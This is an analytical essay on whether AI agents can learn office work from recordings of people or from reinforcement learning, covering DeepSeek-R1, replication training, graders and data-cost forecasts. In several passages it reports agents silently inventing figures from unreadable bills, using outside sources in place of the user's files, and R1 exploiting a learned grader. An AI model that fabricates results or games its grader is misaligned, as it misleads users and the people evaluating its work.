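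At this level, people and agents worked in much the same way, with 83 per cent of steps in common, nearly always in the same order. But people carried out those steps in Excel, PowerPoint and other programs with visible controls, while agents wrote code 93.8 per cent of the time. Agents usually did so even for design work, such as web pages and slides, and even when their developers had trained them to use a screen.

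This is a serious problem for a plan to train agents on clicks. Meta wanted its models to get better at using dropdown menus, but an agent that can edit a spreadsheet with a short program may never need to open a menu. The program is also faster and less likely to make a mistake when cleaning up 10,000 rows of data, so copying a person's mouse movements could teach an agent a worse way to do the job.

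The agents' success rates, though, were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't read the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for others. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap is probably out of date. Their tendency to work by writing programs may last longer, since programming is one of the things language models do best.

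The researchers also gave an agent the steps that a person had followed. With these steps, the agent looked at the scanned bills one at a time, recorded the figures from each, and combined them correctly. The steps didn't help in a data-analysis task where the agent couldn't find the right files, probably because it already had a workable approach but couldn't carry it out. These results suggest that human records help most when an agent lacks a workable approach, but each result comes from a single demonstration, and the researchers put the steps in the agent's instructions instead of training it on them.

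An agent still has to use the screen when a program has no other interface or the work depends on how something looks, and recorded clicks can teach it how. For most other work, a developer would do better to extract the steps from a recording and let the agent choose how to carry them out. The recording would then be useful for showing when a person stopped to check a total or went back to reread the instructions, as people in the study often did during long tasks.

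Some of what people did better is visible in the finished work. Two out of three designers made a web page that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one only for laptops. A model could learn to design for all three devices from the pages, without recordings of the designers working.

Recordings of office work also increasingly show people using AI. About a quarter of the human workflows in the study already involved an AI tool. When people used AI for a single step, they worked in almost the same way as before, but when they had it do the whole task, they spent their time reviewing and correcting its output. Recordings of that may be useful for training an agent to supervise other agents, but they don't show how a person does the job unaided. If Bosworth is right about the future of work at Meta, a recording programme that started late enough would mainly capture people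 supervising AI.

### Messages and meetings

None of these experiments tests whether AI agents can learn from recordings how people decide what to do, which is the most ambitious reason for recording office work. The freelancers worked alone on tasks that came with written instructions and an automatic check. They didn't have to persuade a colleague or work out what a customer wanted.

No public result seems to show whether training an agent on a company's meeting transcripts or internal messages improves its work. The closest is probably *SWE-RL*'s side experiment with public pull requests, which had no comparison model trained on the code alone.

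The lack of a published result is only weak evidence that such training fails, because companies that buy archives have reasons to keep a success quiet, both commercial and because the data is sensitive. The high prices paid for some archives show that buyers expect them to be useful, but buyers can be wrong, especially in a market this new.

A developer could test an archive's value without publishing any of its messages. The developer would train one copy of an agent in a simulated company built from the archive and another copy in a simulated company built from invented messages, then compare the two in a third company that neither had seen.

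## Can trial and error replace records of human work?

An agent that can practise in a simulated company, with a reliable score for every attempt, may not need records of how people did the job before. It could try things, keep whatever scores well, and develop its own way of working. This approach is the strongest challenge to the case for process records, and it has worked very well since 2024 on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

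### Where long reasoning came from

Some researchers at OpenAI began with the same complaint as the people who want to record work. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo explained that thought processes are hard to find because people don't write down their inner monologue. In 2021, he had given GPT-3 a problem about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the right total of 322. But this method was unreliable, and GPT-3 couldn't keep reasoning for long.

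OpenAI used RL to have a model develop its own monologue. The result was o1, released in September 2024, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, quote a video in which OpenAI explains this choice. The obvious plan was to train on thinking that people had written out, but OpenAI found that a model using RL to hone its own reasoning could do "even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". The quotation includes no figures, so it's hard to know how good the human-written reasoning was or how much of it OpenAI had tried. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, OpenAI also created a lot of training data that showed models how to reason at greater length, so o1 didn't come from trial and error alone.

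The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and went straight to RL, with no imitation stage in between. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. Training then compared each answer's score, r, with the other scores in its group:

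A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and all 16 have the right format, A is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Any step the model took toward a right answer, such as checking a sum, becomes a little more common.

Before training by trial and error, the model scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. If a model answers a question correctly that often, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 93 per cent of the time. Pretraining had therefore already made the model good enough to start learning by trial and error.

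Practice through reinforcement learning (RL) raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. It also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during RL. At one stage it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

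Guo and colleagues left out imitation on purpose because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They reasoned that the answers people write often omit the moments when they reflect or check. This is close to the argument for process records, since a written solution leaves out the checking just as the clinic's finished booking software doesn't show the check on late bookings. R1-Zero shows that a model can do without polished human solutions, but it is weaker evidence that a model can do without a full record of somebody thinking.

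R1-Zero was trained on human reasoning before it began learning by trial and error. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues say exposed it to a large volume of reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### What a few thousand examples added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1. This model first imitated a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. It then practised on problems with checkable answers, and finally went through another round of imitation and reinforcement learning that included general requests.

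| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after the examples | R1 after RL on checkable problems | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 49.2 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

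Training on a few thousand examples, without any RL, closed most of the gap between the pretrained model's AIME score of 15.6 and R1-Zero's score. But RL without those examples produced a higher score, and the finished R1 scored about the same as R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and nine points lower on the other. The nine-point difference gives some support to the idea that human patterns limit exploration, though the two models went through different amounts and kinds of training.

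For mathematics, then, the examples look like a shortcut. They mattered more for following instructions and answering open-ended requests, where R1-Zero had no direct training and the examples alone added more than 20 points. Other evidence supports the conclusion about tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which RL improved reasoning beyond the limits of fine-tuning on human reasoning.

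### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect the same approach to spread to nearly everything. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but can't teach it what people haven't discovered. An agent's own experience, by contrast, becomes more useful as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

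Most work has no such program. Silver and Sutton would score an agent on what its actions lead to. If an expert rates a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent can't discover a good cake that the expert underrates, but it can if somebody eats the cake and says whether it was good. They call a score based on such results a grounded reward, and they think the world has plenty of them, including profits, exam results, error rates and energy use. They also imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI will have to do the same.

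"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that reinforcement learning mastered many simulated tasks with a precise score but failed to make the leap to open-ended problems in the real world, and that human data gave AI its breadth. The paper argues that the leap is now possible because agents can operate computers and reason in language.

In practice, the difficulty is often that each trial takes a long time. Suppose the clinic's agent tries different reminder times and is rewarded according to the share of appointments filled. If each trial takes four weeks, one clinic can run 13 a year, while R1-Zero's training used more than five million attempts. A thousand clinics could run 13,000 a year, but holidays and flu would also affect the results. The problem is worse for decisions whose results take ten years to appear.

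Old records can supply the results of past trials, a use that Silver and Sutton don't discuss. A clinic that has changed its appointment reminders several times has already run such trials. If it recorded each change and what then happened to its empty slots, an agent could learn from the results without copying anyone's judgement. The agent would still have to allow for whatever else the staff knew when they made each change.

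### Finished software as specification and grader

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose a way to get much more training from artefacts, which they call replication training. The developer gives the model a detailed specification of what an existing program does. The model writes its own version, and the grader runs both. The model succeeds if they behave identically. Training would start with simple command-line tools for encryption, then move on to websites, professional software and games.

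Replication training needs finished programs, which are plentiful on the internet, but no record of how the original programmers worked. In the terms of the clinic example, pretraining teaches the model to predict x, the finished program, so the model has to infer z, the process behind it. In replication training, the model can try any z, and the check is whether it produces x. For a program of 10,000 lines, a successful process will probably include reading the specification closely and noticing and recovering from earlier mistakes, because a model that did none of this would rarely finish.

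The model can't learn this way why anybody wanted the program to behave as it does. A specification for the clinic's software would say that reminders go out 48 hours before an appointment, and a model could get full marks for reproducing this without learning anything about empty slots. Barnett and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They say that exact copying is a somewhat artificial task and that good tests take a lot of engineering. They also doubt that replication training would be the last step to automating all work, since a model that is superb at writing software to a specification may still be a poor manager.

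AI developers already turn old programming work into training tasks on a large scale. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated procedure that started from 450,000 pull requests on GitHub. It kept a task only if the programmer's change made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked before. About 21,000 tasks, under 5 per cent, met these conditions. A pull request is a process record, but here it supplies a problem and a grader instead of steps to copy. Another method uses no record of past changes and instead has a language model plant bugs in working code.

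### Training on outcomes inside an organisation

In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick applies Sutton's "bitter lesson" to companies. The lesson is that AI systems built on human knowledge of a problem tend to lose to general methods with more computing power. Companies now spend months mapping their messy procedures before they bring in AI. Mollick suggests that they might only have to define a good sales report or a good customer conversation, give the AI enough examples, and let it work out the steps itself.

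He compared two agents. Manus followed instructions that its makers had written by hand, including how to draw up a to-do list, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent with RL on final outcomes. Both made a reasonable chart of chess ratings, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources. When he asked for a working Excel file, ChatGPT agent's file worked and Manus's had errors. This is one comparison between two products that differed in many ways. Manus's instructions also came from engineers designing an agent, not from recordings of analysts, so the comparison tests hand-written procedure more than it tests process records.

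Scoring only the output can also reward made-up results. In the study of freelancers, the agent that couldn't read scanned bills invented the figures and produced a tidy spreadsheet. A grader that saw only the spreadsheet might have passed it, and training would then have taught the agent to invent more. Mollick allows that organisations may be too complex for an AI that doesn't understand them, and one of his readers points out that a seemingly useless meeting may be what keeps a team together.

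### Proofs and programs that a computer can check

The results of 2026 are strong evidence that models can do advanced work where checking is automatic. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Alpöge steered the approach for much of the way, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

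In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard without this translation. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people had to mark them.

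Programming contests are similar, except that tests check the solutions. Guo and colleagues report results for Codeforces, a website that runs such contests with problems set by people. R1-Zero outscored about 80 per cent of human contestants after RL alone, and the finished R1 outscored about 96 per cent.

The models had learned from an enormous amount of published mathematics and code, so these results don't show that they could have succeeded without human work. But hardly any of that mathematics records how people found their proofs. If solving olympiad problems required recordings of mathematicians at work, the results would be very hard to explain. People still chose the targets, and they chose ones where everybody already agreed on what counted as success.

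### Taste, clients and other things without a test

No program can check whether a research idea deserves a year of somebody's time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this kind of judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs they judged with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the final choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

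With 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The gap between 60 and 77 is less likely to be luck. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and couldn't search the web.

A deeper objection is that models can disagree with experts and still be right. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that models often preferred a different next step from the one a paper's authors had proposed, and that different models shared some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct. The models may see something that people miss, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence against that. It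 compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked up the field's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human ones on chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper.

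Those are still ratings of what experts expect, which is what Silver and Sutton distrust. Sometimes expectations can be checked against results. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose small experiments that build on a recent paper, and compared what the agents expected with the outcome of every proposal. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, accounted for most of the proposals that went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious. So at least one part of taste, guessing which small experiment will be informative, differs a good deal between models and could become a scored task. Scoring large projects this way takes far more resources.

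A model can serve as the judge instead, but many models change their answer when the two options swap places. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of research and engineering taste, therefore presents every question twice, once in each order. Position also influenced which stockings shoppers chose in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

Trial and error is more promising for learning what clients want. Kourabi and Patel describe simulated workplaces where a colleague sends a message halfway through the task to change the request. An agent can also learn to ask questions, which it couldn't easily learn by copying an expert who already knew the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That's a company describing its own product, but practice could plausibly teach this skill. Inventing the client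 is harder, because someone has to decide what the simulated client wants, and real clients may not know what they want until they see the result.

### Do skills learned by practice carry over?

The missing graders would matter much less if RL on mathematics and code made a model better at everything, but DeepSeek's table suggests that it doesn't. The main change between the second and third columns was RL on checkable problems. The AIME score rose by 15 points and the bug-fixing score by 5, but the instruction-following score barely moved and the score for open-ended requests fell by almost 4. Commenters on *o1 a technical primer* noticed that o1 similarly improved greatly in mathematics and code but hardly at all in creative writing.

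Barnett and colleagues agreed in 2025 that models trained on a few narrow environments became unreliable outside them. They predicted that training on thousands of varied environments would fix this, much as training on varied text had made GPT-3 useful for tasks it had never trained on. Later that year, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that better environments would bring a sudden jump. He thought companies had been improving their environments all along, so the existing pace of progress already included the benefit. He also expected models' skill at easily checked tasks to outpace their usefulness in real work, though he still expected them to be quite useful.

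The replies to Greenblatt offer a little anecdotal evidence that the training could be narrow. Programmers disagreed sharply about whether GPT-5 was good at longer coding jobs, seemingly in part because it worked far better in OpenAI's own Codex tool than in Cursor. One took this as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model specifically for Codex.

More recent evidence is more favourable to transfer. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. The model did far more than repeat what it had practised, although the result doesn't separate the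 contribution of RL from that of pretraining. Completing a level is also a much clearer goal than most people have at work.

Models can also practice open-ended tasks directly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) first trained a model on examples, then used RL on ordinary chat. Before RL, the model tended to plan an answer straight through. Afterwards, it often revised earlier parts of its plan, much as R1-Zero had learned to do with equations.

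### Human records as a start and as a standard

Most of these systems combined people's work with the model's own practice. AlphaProof started from human proofs and R1 from examples in a human style. *Self-Improving Training &amp; Thinking* first trains a model to imitate a teacher's thoughts, then uses RL to favour thoughts that lead to good text, because imitation alone doesn't reward a thought for being useful. Starting from human work matters most where a model would otherwise almost never succeed, as with the diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. After that, the model can learn from its own attempts, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers save the logs of earlier training runs and use them to train later models.

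People's contribution to the grader looks more durable. Kourabi and Patel credit RL and other late-stage training for 18 months of gains at OpenAI, during which o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model. But that training took a lot of human labour. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals designed the tasks, wrote expected solutions and drew up the marking schemes. They had to describe what good work looks like, though few had to record how they work.

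Process records could help with this. Baig and colleagues say that letting researchers argue before they settled their scores was important for getting them to agree. A recording of such an argument contains reasons for preferring one proposal to another, which a developer could turn into a marking scheme. A manager's comments on rejected drafts would serve the same purpose. For the clinic, the most useful records might be of the changes the manager turned down, the objections raised at the time, and the number of slots that stayed empty after the changes that went ahead.

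However, a grader based on human judgement becomes less reliable the longer a model trains against it. DeepSeek used a learned model of preferences to score general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final round of RL, because with more steps R1 began to exploit the grader's weaknesses. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples from human annotators and a short period of RL. A company that trained an agent against its managers' recorded standards would probably have the same problem, and would have to keep asking the managers to judge the agent's latest work.

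## How much data would it take, and what follows for forecasts?

Recording people at work takes human time, and so does building practice tasks for a model. Two published estimates suggest how much, one for practice tasks and the other for recordings. They use different kinds of year, so I convert both to hours below.

### Thousands of years of practice

Barnett and colleagues start with DeepSeek-R1, which by their count was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to work through them all, or nearly six years without sleep. They estimate that this reinforcement learning (RL) stage took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what a leading developer used for pretraining in 2025. A developer that used as much computing for RL as for pretraining, and trained the way DeepSeek did, would need a thousand times as many problems.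 Those would take a person 50 million hours, or about 6,000 years, and Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

At 2,000 hours a year, those 50 million hours would take one person 25,000 years. Barnett and colleagues compare the total with Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V, each of which took roughly 10,000 years of human effort. Those are presumably working years, so the work in the practice set is closer to that of two or three such projects than to that of one.

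The 50 million hours measure how long the tasks would take a person, but people only have to build the tasks and their graders. The cost depends heavily on how long each task is. If each takes five minutes, the developer needs 600 million tasks, which would cost $120 billion even at $200 apiece, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's interviewees gave. If each takes a full working day, about 6 million are enough, and they would cost between $1.25 billion and $12.5 billion at the same range of prices. Long tasks are harder to build, so $1.25 billion is optimistic. Replication training is attractive partly because it gets long tasks from software that already exists.

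Also, the estimate is the number of tasks that would use up a certain amount of computing, not the number a model needs before it can do a job. It assumes that future models will attempt each task about as often as R1 did. If they made ten times as many attempts at each task, the same amount of computing would cover only 600 years of tasks. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on this.

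### A thousand people for four months

Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. After four months, an AI developer would have 333 working years of experience of that job, which Forethought rounds to 300. The recordings would total about 670,000 hours, 13 times as long as a person would need to work through R1's mathematics problems. Covering 1,000 jobs this way would take a million people.

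Whether 300 years is enough depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a person needs h years in a job to become good at it, a model needs k times as much experience as a person, and n people record their work. The recording then takes

h × k / n

years. The table below assumes that a person needs three years.

| Experience the model needs, compared with a person | Recorded work needed per job | Time with 1,000 people recording | People needed to finish in four months |
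|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 years | About a day | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | Under four months | 900 |
| 1,000 times as much | 3,000 years | 3 years | 9,000 |
| 100,000 times as much | 300,000 years | 300 years | 900,000 |

Forethought expects future models to learn at least as efficiently as people (the first row). Its plan therefore collects about 100 times as much data as such a model would need, and would still work if that forecast were wrong by a factor of 100. It would fail if models stayed 100,000 times less efficient than people, because there may not be 900,000 people who do the job.

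Nobody has measured k well for today's models. It is also unclear what to count, since a new employee starts with about twenty years of life and school, and a model starts with pretraining.

The total also doesn't show what the recordings contain. Recording a thousand accountants from May to August would supply 300 years of accountancy but almost no examples of closing the books for December. If a bakery manager chooses a new flour supplier once every three years, 300 years of bakery management include about 100 such choices, and four months is too short to learn whether any of them was good. Recording more people doesn't help when only one person does a job. Forethought expects a model to shadow that person as an apprentice would, which takes three years if the model learns as efficiently as a person and 300 years if it needs 100 times as much experience.

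### Paying for the data, job by job

In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued that even inefficient models could do white-collar work if developers collected enough of the right data. Douglas claimed that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work". He thought a drop-in AI white-collar worker was "very likely" by 2027 and almost certain by 2030.

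Their reason is economic. Bricken said it would be profitable to teach a model each task individually, because the data is fairly easy to collect and the salaries for the work are so large. A company has to train each worker separately, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

Patel asked whether Douglas meant copying recorded work or practising on tasks built from it. Douglas meant a mixture of both. Long tasks are often easier to judge than short ones, because one can check whether a website stays up or an online business makes money. A model can only learn from such a result if it sometimes gets that far, and training on records of work could help it do so. Douglas said that if a developer could pretrain on "every screen in America", it could set very different practice tasks from those it can set with today's internet. In his account, recordings would give models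 a starting point for practice, as human games did in StarCraft, but across the whole economy.

Process records matter most under this position, but the amount of data required also constrains it most, because it can't assume a more efficient learner. Douglas agreed that there was no evidence of models learning as efficiently as people. If models need 1,000 times as much experience as people do, covering 1,000 jobs would take 9 million people four months, or a million people three years. That is expensive but conceivable. If they need 100,000 times as much, it is infeasible unless practice makes up most of the difference.

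### Learning the job by doing it

Patel thought that the need to supply data for every skill showed how far models had to go. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rates them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve with practice as an employee would. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's comparison with a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down advice for the next one, so that no student ever learns to play. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn on the job as well as a person does.

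Patel sharpened the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying suppliers to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general capability isn't close if they won't. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but argued that it's impractical to run a separate training project for each small task in each laboratory, and that people are useful because they don't need one.

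This is the best objection to Douglas and Bricken's plan, which works for skills that thousands of people share, such as using Excel, but works poorly for practices that differ between companies. Bricken replied that people also need to be shown how to do things, and that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a video of somebody using it. But a person usually needs only one video.

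Patel offers a choice between two conclusions without considering timing. A company that expects to solve continual learning in four years can still make money by teaching its models Excel now. The spending therefore shows only that companies don't expect to solve the problem immediately.

Others doubt that the problem is so deep. Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Zvi also quotes, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but that these differences are of degree and already shrinking. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and says that better management of what a model can look up might solve it by around 2027.

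Changing the model itself is harder. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said, in a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026, that a model starts to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates by imitation. RL updates preserve those abilities better but add little new knowledge. This is a problem for a plan to teach each company's model from its daily records, because the knowledge a new employee lacks is mostly the kind that RL adds slowly. It may be better to put that knowledge in notes the model can look up.

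### Waiting for customers

Reed agrees with Patel that models get good at what they practise, but thinks that much of the practice material can't exist until AI systems are at work in the economy. His deeper reason is that a product's quality depends on what millions of customers turn out to want, which nobody knows until they have had the chance to choose. A simulation can include only the preferences its builder thought of. Patel made a similar point in June 2026, when he asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what practice environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

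Reed expects an AI system that improves only against tests inside a data centre to become better at those tests. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports. He gives no date for his forecast, but he expects AI companies to master one field at a time, perhaps by running businesses themselves, in a process that is slow, expensive and visible to everyone. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reaches the related conclusion that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

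Douglas and Bricken could accept nearly all of this and still expect quick results, because they think the data is worth paying for wherever it has to come from. Reed's argument applies much better to some jobs than others. For example, an adjuster handling routine insurance claims doesn't have to discover what a market wants. Reed's argument is also a weaker case for recording people than it might seem, since a record of how managers ran a company in 2026 won't show how customers respond to what an AI system tries in 2028.

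Each additional deployment would bring less new data. Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed the example of AI consultants, in which each of the first 1,000 copies learns a lot from its clients and each of the next 1,000 learns less, because the earlier copies have already met most of the same problems. If so, a developer needs variety among its customers more than a large number of them.

### Building a better learner first

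Forethought thinks AI companies can avoid most of this work by automating their own research first. Its forecast has three phases. First, developers continue as now until AI is as good as people at AI research. AI then improves AI software very quickly inside data centres, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. AI learns the other jobs only after that, using far more efficient methods it has invented by then. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

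Forethought answers Reed's doubt about perfecting a learning method inside a data centre by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, can learn either. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was meant for text but also works for images and sound. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah and now use it to study string theory. A company could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then test it on something quite different, such as specialised accounting software or a government's computer system.

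This reply is persuasive about methods, but it doesn't refute Reed's main point that a model needs experience of the job, however good the method is. Forethought accepts this, so the two disagree mostly about how long it takes to gather that experience. It would take months if people will share their experience and the model needs only a little, and much longer if the AI has to try things in a market and wait for the results.

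The weakest part of the argument is the record of sample-efficiency gains so far. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. Reed says much the same. Forethought also finds it unclear how far efficiency has improved, and relies on the explosion to improve it. The routes it mentions include models that learn within a single long session and models that write their own practice material.

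#### Could a shortage of data stop the explosion?

Forethought takes seriously two ways that data might hold back the second phase. First, AI would have to learn techniques it had only just invented. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. No such literature will exist when AI invents a replacement, so AI may fall back below human level at using the new technique. Second, developers now improve their data largely by getting more out of human experts and human-made software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to make better examples than any that exist.

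Forethought expects both to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

The conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. Suppose instead that the first advance took 1.5 times as long as expected, and the next three took 3, 6 and 12 times as long, because each new method was further from anything people had written about. The same four steps would take 18 months each, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects otherwise because it thinks AI can get better at learning new ideas from little material, after which the problem goes away. That is plausible, but it assumes some of the efficiency that the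 explosion is supposed to produce.

Forethought is less confident about the first phase. Models have plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement. If skills from RL don't carry over well, developers may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the work. Process records might therefore matter most at the beginning, and for a single occupation, AI research. An AI company is unusually well placed to collect them because it employs the researchers, owns the records and can see at once whether a new model does the work better.

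#### Patel changes his mind

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. By November 2026, he thought something close to this would probably happen. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

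AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. It had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although it still showed little ability to ask deep questions or invent new fields. Patel thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because AI companies are less interested in understanding than mathematicians are. They mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying many.

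In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that current models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack, and that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his view of who will supply those abilities and how soon.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. He expects models to be superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, and expects this to make experiments much easier to run. He doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature", but Forethought's third phase requires a learner that is dramatically different.

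### Would companies share their records?

Forethought's four-month estimate assumes that everybody cooperates. Forethought considers refusal a bigger uncertainty than the recording itself, and companies have good reason to refuse. A company's private knowledge often protects it from competitors. If it lets an AI developer train on that knowledge, the developer can sell the result to those competitors. Suppliers of business AI know this and usually promise never to train on a customer's data.

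One solution is to pay more than the secret is worth to the company. A model trained on one logistics firm's records could be useful to every logistics firm, so a developer could in principle offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Some chief executives would refuse because they want to keep running their business, and others would hold out for a better price. Holding out works if the firm's records are unlike anyone else's, but if ten firms have much the same records, the other nine archives become nearly worthless once one firm sells.

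The other solution is an exclusive deal, in which the developer trains a model on the company's records and only that company may use the model. Forethought finds this more convincing, and so do I, but it makes sample efficiency matter far more. Suppose 50 people at the firm do the job. A model that learns as efficiently as a person would get the three years of experience it needs in about three weeks. A model that needs 100 times as much would have to wait six years, because it couldn't use other firms' records to shorten the wait. Exclusive deals are therefore much better suited to the world Forethought predicts than to the one Douglas and Bricken describe, in which developers need to pool records from thousands of workplaces.

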